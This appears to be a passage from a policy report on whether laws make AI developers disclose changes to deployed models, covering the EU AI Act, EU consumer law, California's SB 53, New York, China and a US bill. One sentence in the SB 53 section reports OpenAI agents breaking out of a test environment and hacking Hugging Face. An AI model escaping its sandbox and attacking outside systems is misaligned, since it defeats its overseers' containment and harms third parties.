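Some of this testing may breach the terms of service. Six of the nine developers in the scorecard restrict it in some way. Cohere, which has the highest percentage on the scorecard, explicitly forbids use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which a company could stretch to cover benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI bans competitive benchmarking outright.

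Abraham and Bucknall count an explicit ban and a loosely worded competition clause as the same thing, which slightly overstates the restrictions. Testing companies such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI regularly publish scores for these developers' models. The one enforcement case Abraham and Bucknall describe involved a direct competitor. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and according to press reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns.

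Developers who tolerate this research still haven't permitted it. A company can close the account of an academic who publishes evidence of an unannounced change to its model, and that threat may deter her even if the company never carries it out. A law that required disclosure but left these clauses in place would depend heavily on developers to report on themselves.

### Tying a name to a model

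Developers could make much of this investigation unnecessary. Replicate labels its deployments with content hashes and keeps old versions available under them, so a tester can rerun her test on the earlier one. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it serves each model. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the link between evaluations and served models is missing because of what companies choose to expose, not because of a technical barrier.

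That is convincing for hosts of open models, where anyone can download the weights and compute a fingerprint of them. It needs some qualification for closed models. A developer could publish a hash of its weights in the system card without revealing anything about the weights, but customers would still have to trust that the company was running the files it had named. Cryptographers have designed proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, which would remove the need for that trust. Chauvin and colleagues report that one such scheme, zkLLM, takes several minutes per proof for a model of 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow for a chatbot. A faster method called TOPLOC still needs the provider's cooperation.

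A hash of the weights would also have stayed the same through all three Claude Code changes and through OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-4o conversations. To cover such cases, a developer would have to give the system prompt, classifiers and routing rules separate version numbers, and report with each answer which versions produced it. Companies that release software several times a week already keep such records for their engineers. They would need to decide how much of those records to show customers, particularly for safety classifiers.

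## The EU AI Act and EU consumer law

EU law requires developers to keep some records of how their models change and to show parts of those records to certain people. Most of these duties come from the AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. The Act has one set of rules for AI systems with sensitive uses and another for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. Neither set gives ordinary chatbot users a right to be told when the chatbot changes. For that, they have to rely on a 2019 consumer directive, which predates ChatGPT by three years.

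### High-risk systems

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it serves a listed purpose, such as ranking job applicants, scoring credit or marking exams, or if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device. An ordinary chatbot might qualify too. Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a system presented as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless its maker excludes the high-risk uses, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown.

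The provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it and markets it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. This checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification.

Article 3(23) sets two tests for a substantial modification, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the first assessment, and the change must either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. For a tool that ranks job applicants, a new colour scheme would not meet the second test. Retraining that made the tool less accurate for older applicants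 could affect compliance, and using it to choose whom to dismiss would alter its purpose.

A provider can avoid reassessment by planning ahead. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in advance, but it mentions only systems that continue to learn after release. Most language models don't; their developers replace them with retrained versions. Their providers can still rely on the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23), which excludes planned changes to any system. The maker of the hiring tool could write into its first assessment that it will adopt a newer model every quarter, as long as error rates for each group of applicants stay within stated limits. Under Article 13, it must also describe planned changes in its instructions for employers. Employers would therefore be told about the plan, but might not be told each time the model changes.

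Reassessment need not delay a change for long. For most of the listed purposes the provider assesses itself, so the delay lasts only as long as its own testing. But neither Article 3(23) nor Article 43(4) has an exception for urgent fixes. Article 20 requires a provider to correct a non-compliant system immediately, yet a correction that restores compliance also "affects" compliance, read literally, and so could itself require reassessment. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, and these could settle which rule comes first. Mayer Brown's July 2026 summary covers new guidance on high-risk classification, general-purpose models and transparency, but none on substantial modification.

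The rule is also awkward for a company that builds its high-risk system on someone else's model. If the hiring tool calls an alias and the model's developer points the alias to a new version, the tool changes without its provider doing anything. The definition doesn't require the provider to have made the change itself, so the provider may need a new assessment because of an update it hasn't heard about. Article 25(4) partly solves this by requiring the two companies to have a written agreement on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, which could include notice of model changes. The 2026 amendment added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching this article. Until agreements commonly include such notice, using a snapshot is safer.

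Even a well-enforced rule on substantial modification would miss changes that matter to users. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that a permitted update can still change how well a system performs for one group of people or how its interface presents results. A doctor or recruiter should then rely on the system differently, but the rule would not require a new assessment.

None of these rules applies yet. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The delay gives standards bodies and the Commission time to finish their technical guidance. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly after it. A company with an older system therefore has a reason to avoid significant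 design changes, even ones that would improve it.

### Documentation for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They cover models from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, however customers use them. Article 53 requires a developer to keep two sets of documentation up to date, one for regulators and one for downstream developers.

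The regulators' set follows Annex XI. It describes the model's architecture, training methods, data, computing resources, energy use and evaluation results. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, is the main reader but gets the documents only if it asks for them. The other set follows Annex XII, and developers must make it available to businesses that build on the model or intend to. According to the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, a template for both sets, businesses should get their part without having to ask.

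The minimum list in Annex XII covers the model's tasks, release date, licence, architecture and related software versions, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training data. It does not include refusal rates, test scores or a list of changes. But Article 53 also has a broader requirement that the documents give downstream developers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A European business in Jack Darcy's position could argue that a new tendency to refuse accounts of sexual violence is a limitation, and that documents that do not mention it are out of date. Its case would be decent, but weaker on how soon the documents had to be updated, because Article 53 sets no deadline.

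The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, part of a voluntary code discussed below, commits companies that sign it to updating their documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model. They must also keep the earlier documents for ten years after the model's release. If a downstream developer asks for more information, they must normally provide it within 14 days. The AI Office could use the old documents to reconstruct what a company had told its customers at the time of a disputed change, which is hard to do from a web page that the company keeps editing.

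Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro models updated in spring 2025. Open models are exempt from both documentation duties if their weights and other key details are public, unless they pose systemic risk.

### The Code of Practice

The Act has extra rules for models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

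Article 55 does not state when an update requires a new evaluation, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which independent experts drafted, does. Its central document is the Model Report, in which a company explains to the AI Office why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The report also contains test results, the system prompt and a description of the safeguards.

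A company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". Examples include material changes to what the model can do or tends to do, whether through further training, new tools or more computation for each answer. Serious incidents, near misses, new ways of using the model and research suggesting that the original tests were inaccurate can also count.

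| Event | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It deliberately makes a change that undermines the justification | Complete a full risk assessment and update the Model Report | Before releasing the change |
| Something else undermines the justification | Update the Model Report | Within a reasonable time of learning about it |
| It approves an updated Model Report | Give the AI Office access | Five business days, or up to 15 more if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report |
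| It has one of its most capable models on the market | Send an updated Model Report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| It changes its general safety framework | Give the AI Office the new version, with a dated changelog | Five business days after approving it |
| It learns that its model played a part in a serious incident | Send an initial report | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

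The first deadline can delay a launch, but the AI Office doesn't have to approve anything. A company could approve its report on Monday, release the new version that afternoon and give the AI Office access the following Monday, so the AI Office may learn of a major update from the news.

These triggers sensibly let a company strengthen a safeguard at once, because doing so doesn't undermine the argument that its model is safe. The cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic trained in June 2026 is an example, though the jailbreak that prompted it may have been a near miss that required a report afterwards. Weakening a safeguard can require a new assessment first. If Anthropic's justification for Fable 5 relied on blocking almost all biology questions, the company had to finish a new assessment before loosening that filter in August.

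They would have done little about the other incidents. OpenAI thought its GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a subtle improvement, so it would have seen no grounds to revise a Model Report before the launch. It withdrew the update within days, probably before a revision would have been due. A tool can also become much less useful without any change in systemic risk. None of the three Claude Code changes made the model more dangerous, and one reduced the computation it used.

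The duty to report incidents might have covered some of the later harm to ChatGPT users. Serious harm to a person's mental health counts as a serious incident, and a company must make its first report within 15 days if its model directly or indirectly led to the harm. It can provide the required causal analysis later. The chapter also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for companies to stay silent.

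The public gets much less information. Companies publish summaries of their Model Reports and updates only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken a safeguard. Model Reports must have a changelog with version numbers and dates, but it goes to the AI Office and need not appear in the public summary.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and AI21, which were also in Abraham and Bucknall's survey, are not listed. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, must demonstrate compliance in other ways and report their measures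 to the AI Office. Signing does not prove compliance, although the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

### Why computing thresholds miss small changes

In July 2025 the Commission also published guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover. They address whether a retrained model counts as a new one and whether a business that modifies another company's model takes over the developer's duties.

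The guidelines treat a developer's own changes to a model as part of that model's lifecycle. The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first stage, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. It covers everything the developer does to the model after that, including training after release. The developer must keep the model's documents current however little computation a change uses, but a retrained model doesn't count as a new model. DeepSeek's retrained V4-Flash of July 2026 would be a new version of an existing model.

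A business that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then cover only what it changed. If the business does not know how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models. The Commission generally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations.

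Typical changes fall far below these limits. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) per token of training text. The examples below use invented but realistic sizes and compare the resulting computation with a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

| Change | Calculation | Training operations | Share of the threshold |
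|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | No training | 0 | None |
| New safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 million tokens | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 | 4.8 × 10^18 | About one 700,000th |
| Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 10^9 | 6 × 10^20 | About one 5,600th |

A longer system prompt slightly increases the computation needed for each answer, but that computation is not training. A separate classifier arguably doesn't modify the model. A business could give a model a new personality, block half its answers and fine-tune it for months without crossing the training computation threshold.

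The one-third threshold is reasonable for the Commission's purpose, because thousands of businesses fine-tune models and few of them could write documentation for a model they didn't build. But the amount of computation used to change a model doesn't show how much the change affects users. The edit that made Grok bring up South African politics in May 2025 required no training. A disclosure rule that used the same threshold would not cover that edit or any of the system-level changes described so far.

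A developer could also cross the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk through later training, because the threshold applies to the total computation used to train a model. The developer would then have two weeks to notify the Commission. Fine-tuning on the scale shown in the table would take a model over the threshold only if it was already within 0.006% of it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models in their first year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to a model and order a recall. It can also fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

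If a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate its model through the API or by other technical means, including source code. The Office could use this power to check published safety scores in a way that outside testers can't. For example, an official could ask OpenAI which snapshot produced the scores in its GPT-5 system card, then run the same tests on that snapshot. Companies that give misleading answers risk a fine.

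The Commission depends partly on others to notice that a model has changed. Under Article 89, downstream developers can lodge a complaint, but they have to identify the rule they think the model's developer broke and explain why. Someone whose app has stopped working may not have that information. The log-probability tests could provide some of it by showing when the model changed, without relying on its developer's account.

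Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's note on the Omnibus, reports that the AI Office has taken over from national regulators the supervision of systems built on general-purpose models. This makes chatbots easier to supervise, because the same officials could examine both OpenAI's models and the ChatGPT software around them. But the Act has few rules for ordinary chatbots. Under Article 50, a company must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it need not tell them which model is answering or when the model changed.

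### The Digital Content Directive

EU consumer law is stricter on this point. Since January 2022, national laws implementing the Digital Content Directive (2019/770) have governed consumer contracts for digital products. The directive covers streaming services, apps and online storage, and its definition of a digital service is broad enough to include a chatbot. The AI Act explicitly leaves consumer law in place.

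The directive protects people who use a service outside their trade or profession, whether they pay for it or provide personal data instead. Those who provide data instead of paying are not covered if the company uses the data only to supply the service or meet legal requirements. A student with a free ChatGPT account would probably qualify if OpenAI also used her conversations for training. A business that calls an API would not, nor would a freelance programmer who uses Claude Code mainly for work.

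Article 19 applies when a company changes a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it in conformity, meaning that it still works as the contract promises and as consumers can reasonably expect. The company must meet these conditions:

- The contract allows such changes and gives a valid reason for them.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The company informs the consumer of the change clearly and comprehensibly.

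If the change causes more than minor harm to the consumer's access to or use of the service, the company must also describe the change and its timing reasonably in advance, on a durable medium such as email. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of getting the information or of the change itself, whichever is later. She does not have this right if the company lets her keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service remains in conformity.

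Read literally, the duty to inform covers even minor changes and improvements, so a company that gives its chatbot a new personality without telling users may already be breaking EU law. The company could reply that ordinary tuning is part of the service people signed up for, since nobody expects a chatbot to give identical answers for a year. That argument seems fair for a tiny adjustment to a system prompt, but much less so for replacing the model.

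A changelog might satisfy the basic duty if users can easily find and understand it. The standard is higher for harmful changes, which require advance notice on a durable medium. In *Content Services*, a 2012 case about an earlier consumer law, the EU's Court of Justice held that sending consumers a link to a company's website did not give them information on a durable medium. By that reasoning, a release note on OpenAI's site would not count as advance notice of a harmful change.

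#### Applying it to a chatbot

The withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT is the clearest candidate for the stronger duty. OpenAI restored the model to paying users in August 2025, which is roughly what Article 19 allows as an alternative to letting people end their contracts. The directive does not define "reasonably in advance", and a court might accept the fifteen days' notice OpenAI gave before the final retirement in February 2026, since people can cancel monthly.

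A court would judge the seriousness of the harm by an objective standard rather than by how upset a particular user felt. The directive's recitals call for a comparison with the quality, functions and other main features that are normal for services of that kind. A user who had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend might therefore lose, on the ground that GPT-5 was as good or better at most tasks. The safety routing of September 2025 is harder to judge. It took away control over which model answered, a feature people had paid for, but OpenAI could argue that safer replies to distressed users were necessary to keep the service in conformity.

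That argument matters for urgent fixes, because if a fix is needed to keep the service in conformity, the conditions in Article 19 of the directive do not apply and the company can act immediately. Article 8 still requires the company to tell consumers about the update, including when it is a security update. From 11 December 2027, the EU Cyber Resilience Act will add further rules on security updates.

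Bugs come under different articles. A consumer who used Claude Code for a hobby in April 2026 could have argued that the caching bug meant the tool did not conform to the contract. The usual remedies are a repair, a price reduction or, if the fault is more than minor, an end to the contract. For a continuing service, the company has to prove that the service conformed at the time. This helps consumers a good deal, since they can't see the company's logs. But an intermittent fault that makes answers slightly worse is hard even to describe to a court, and a 3% drop on one evaluation would probably count as minor.

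The right to leave is weak in practice. Monthly subscribers can cancel anyway, and people with free accounts get no money back. The right is more useful to someone who has paid for a year, because they could recover the money for the remaining months. Few people would sue over a subscription of about €20 a month, so enforcement depends on consumer associations. EU law lets them bring collective actions over breaches of this directive and of the AI Act.

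### What three recipients would learn of one update

Suppose a developer that has signed the full code retrains its most capable model to refuse detailed accounts of sexual violence. On the same day, it puts the new version into its chatbot and behind an API alias. Three parties have an interest in the change: a subscriber using the chatbot to write a memoir, a European business with an app like Darcy's, and the AI Office.

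| Recipient | What the developer must tell them | When |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | That the service has changed; if the harm is more than minor, also the details and her right to leave | With the change, or reasonably in advance by email if the harm is more than minor |
| Business using the API | Whatever is needed to keep its documentation of the model's limitations up to date | No fixed date, but normally within 14 days if it asks for more information |
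| AI Office | Probably nothing at first, because stricter refusals do not weaken the case that the model is safe | On request, or in the next six-monthly Model Report |

On paper, the subscriber has the strongest position. The developer could argue that the new refusals were a safety fix that kept the service in conformity, in which case she would get only a simple notice. That notice would still go to her directly, and the law does not distinguish between changes to weights, system prompts and classifiers.

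The business has less protection, even though it has more to lose. Its clients may be in the middle of an interview when the refusals begin, but neither law gives it a right to advance notice or to the old version. If its contract required notice, it could enforce that requirement. Otherwise it could request the updated documentation, wait up to two weeks for it, and complain to the AI Office, which might not already know about the change.

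## Laws in California, New York and China, and bills in the US Congress

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Lawmakers usually identify frontier models, the most capable ones, by the amount of computation used to train them. Congress has several proposals before it but has not passed a comparable law. Since 2022, China has required some online services to register their algorithms and report changes to the registered details.

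### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, too late to apply to the GPT-4o and Gemini updates of spring 2025.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The developer does not need approval, and there is no waiting period. The report gives the model's release date, languages, output formats, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A "large" developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage,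 in a single incident.

No item on this list requires developers to say what has changed. A developer could comply by publishing a new report on the modified model, and customers would have to compare it with the old one to find the differences. If the change affected only the model's tone or its willingness to discuss a subject, the two reports might differ only in their dates.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that explains how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The company must follow its framework, and the state can fine it if it doesn't. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they don't have to write a framework, so customers have no published test for judging whether these developers should have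 reported a change.

A sensible reason to let companies write the test is that they know their models better than legislators do and can revise it as the technology changes. But a test written for a framework about catastrophic risk will probably cover only that risk, so a company could make its model much more flattering without having to report the change.

A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), points out that SB 53 does not define this term either. Under the 30-day deadline, a company could arguably loosen its test for substantial modification, release a changed model the next day, and publish the looser test four weeks later.

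A dispute in February 2026 gives some idea of how rules that companies write for themselves work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The dispute was about safeguards rather than whether the model was new or modified, but a company accused of missing a substantial modification could defend itself in the same way, by explaining what it had meant by its own rules.

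SB 53 has no exception for urgent fixes, but one is hardly necessary. A new safety classifier would rarely make a model "substantially modified" under any likely test. If a fix did count, the developer could publish the report when it deployed the fix and redact details that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity. If the developer's framework required a new risk assessment, that would take longer.

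### Models below the threshold

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later confirmed on X that the operations counted include reinforcement learning. Another LessWrong user noted that, given the statement's wording, the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above SB 53's threshold.

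Anthropic therefore has no duty to publish reports for most of the year's Claude models, either when it releases them or when it changes them. It publishes system cards anyway, so customers may not have noticed a difference. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning such practices later, but the law doesn't prevent this for models below the threshold.

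Later training can bring a model into scope because the total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Operations added | Running total | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 7 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 2 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | No |
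| New system prompt after release | 0 | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Retraining after release | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |

The developer would have to publish a transparency report when it deployed the retrained version, even though the retraining was the smallest of the three training steps. It would not have to publish anything about the new system prompt. The text doesn't mention computation used to generate one model's training data with another model, so a developer could reasonably leave that computation out of the total.

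When a company changes a model without publishing anything, outsiders can't easily tell whether it broke the law or the law didn't apply. A model below the computation threshold needs no report, and a transparency report need not state how much computation the developer used.

An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but amendments removed that power, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Instead, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Kaplan's disclosure gives the department a good reason to propose a definition that doesn't rely on computation alone, though only the legislature can change it.

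Enforcement is similarly limited. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an AI policy group, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on whistleblowers, the press and its own suspicions. SB 53 does protect some employees who report violations, and they are probably the most likely source of evidence that a company ignored its own test for a modified model.

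The law's rules on reporting incidents are also narrow. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, but the state said the hack did not meet the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

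In November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration recommended that California set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage, including deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Independent testing after release could detect changes that a company considers too small to report, but the legislature has not yet acted on these recommendations.

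#### A broader trigger in another California law

California's Training Data Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day as SB 53, has no computing threshold. According to the legislative summary on CalMatters, a developer must post documentation about its training data before making a generative AI service, or a "substantial modification" of one, available to Californians. The act defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that materially changes how the service works or performs, including through retraining or fine-tuning.

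That definition is much closer to what customers care about because it covers the service as well as the model. A new system prompt could therefore count if its effect was large enough, and the April 2025 update to GPT-4o probably would have. But the developer has to disclose only its training data, which would not have revealed the flattery. California's other law requires more useful disclosures.

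### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's amended act largely copies California's rules on changes to models. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the threshold is the same 10^26 operations. The main differences are that New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days, and that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

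The new office may matter more for change notices than anything in the law's text, because a specialist regulator that reads several companies' frameworks can notice if one of them treats almost nothing as a substantial modification. Since New York copied California, companies don't have to satisfy two different tests for the same update, but a model below California's threshold is also below New York's.

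*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while letting government verify what they report. It credits SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. The approach depends on verification, which is still weaker than the trust component when it comes to changes to deployed models.

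### China's filing rules

China's rules are older and more direct. Article 24 of its 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms requires a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people to register with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the provider's name, the service's form and field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. If any of these details change, the provider must update the filing within ten working days of the change.

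Article 17 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI extends this duty to chatbots and similar services that can influence opinion in the same way, and also requires a security assessment. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API, but not models that a company only develops or uses internally.

Whether an update requires a new filing depends on how much detail the old one contained. When DeepSeek retrained V4-Flash in July 2026, the provider's name and the type of algorithm presumably stayed the same, but the self-assessment might have gone out of date, in which case the ten days would have begun. A detailed self-assessment therefore creates more work later, which gives companies a reason to keep theirs general.

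A Chinese technical standard from 2024 fills part of this gap. Under the standard, providers should repeat their own safety assessment after important updates and upgrades to a model, though it doesn't specify which updates are important. The assessment comes after the update, so it need not delay an urgent fix. The ten working days for the filing don't delay one either.

The notice goes to the regulator. The public can look up registered services, and apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use, but users don't receive a description of each change. The rules serve purposes that few democracies would want to copy. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values", so officials have a strong reason to care when a provider changes its political filters, and a less obvious one when a chatbot becomes worse at coding. The filing deadline is still a useful precedent because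 it is short and fixed, and it starts when the registered details change, so the regulator doesn't first have to decide how serious the change is.

### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

A bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 8094, on 26 March 2026. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to write disclosure rules within a year. The rules would apply 90 days after the FTC issued them.

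The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers to publish a model's version and release date, its foreseen limitations, its test results and "an overview of past edits". None of the other American texts in this section explicitly requires a history of changes. The information would appear on the developer's own site in a form consumers can read and on an FTC site in a machine-readable format. A business could check the FTC site automatically every morning to learn which of its suppliers' models had changed.

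The bill does not define an "edit" or give a deadline for recording one. The FTC would have to decide whether new system prompts, classifiers and routing rules count as edits to the model, and whether "overview" means a dated list or a paragraph. If it chose the narrowest reading, developers could leave out all three Claude Code changes.

The bill's scope is much wider than SB 53's. A company is covered if its model meets any one of four conditions:

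- It performs well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, consumer protection or civil rights, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users, including people who reach it through other companies' products.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month.
- Its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, including later training.

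The second condition would cover a popular Claude model regardless of the resources used to train it. It also reflects potential harm better, because a bad update to a small model with 100 million users affects more people than a bad update to a huge model with few users.

A covered company that builds its model on another covered company's model would have to link to the original developer's disclosures and follow the rules for any "significant change, retraining, or adaptation" of its own. Unlike the EU's rule for modified models, this requirement doesn't depend on the amount of computation used. Fully open-source models are exempt, but the bill doesn't define "fully open-source" either, so it is unclear whether a developer such as DeepSeek, which releases weights but not training data, would qualify.

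The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. According to the law firm blog Alston Privacy, it was unlikely to pass unchanged. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Federal threats to the state laws

H.R. 8094 has no clause overriding state law, so California and New York could keep their rules if it passed. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the administration needs to win in court or persuade Congress to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium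 on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Congress may still override the states as part of a broader deal. A federal bill drafted by Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, would effectively have made the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop an AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. That would be hard to reconcile with the shutdown power California wants. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

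Developers serve the same models in every state, so replacing the state laws with a good federal rule on model changes would be an improvement. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, it would remove the only American duty, though a weak one, to report substantial modifications of frontier models.

### Anthropic's 2025 proposal

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a simpler plan published in 2025, would require a system card when a developer deploys a new model or adds "a substantial and new capability" to an existing one. The card would summarise the developer's tests, their results and any safeguards it had to add.

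This trigger would not have required notice of Gemini's refusals, GPT-4o's flattery or Claude Code's forgetfulness, since none of them was a new capability. It makes more sense for the risks the proposal addresses, which are weapons of mass destruction and models that act against their developers' intentions, because those risks usually come from new capabilities.

Anthropic later summarized its plan in broader terms. In a post on SB 53, it described system cards that developers update if they have "substantially modified" a model, which could include a loss of ability or a new pattern of refusals. The company did not explain the difference, and may have borrowed California's phrase without meaning to widen its proposal.

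The 2025 plan would also give a company 30 days to correct a violation. That is reasonable for a badly written risk framework but too long for a late change notice, because a business whose product breaks after a change needs the information within days.

Anthropic has an interest here, since it already publishes long system cards and a law requiring them would burden its less open competitors more. Because of that interest, its support also suggests that a leading developer thinks it can publish a safety document with each major release without giving away anything vital.

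### Trade secrets, compelled speech and small firms

Developers worry that disclosures will reveal trade secrets to competitors, such as how they retrained a model or which reward signals they changed. SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets, but the company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. Anthropic's proposal also allows redactions for confidential business information, a broader category that could cover most of an accurate changelog.

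H.R. 8094 is stricter, because it permits redactions for security, public safety and compliance with federal law, but not for trade secrets. Much of what it requires is only a summary or a "broad description", which limits the risk of exposing trade secrets. But it also requires information on the computing power used to train and run a model, which many companies keep private. The trade secret objection is therefore stronger against that requirement than against a notice giving a version, a date and the component that changed, which wouldn't tell a competitor how to reproduce the change.

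The First Amendment raises a different problem, because it limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, the social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, because it thought the law forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

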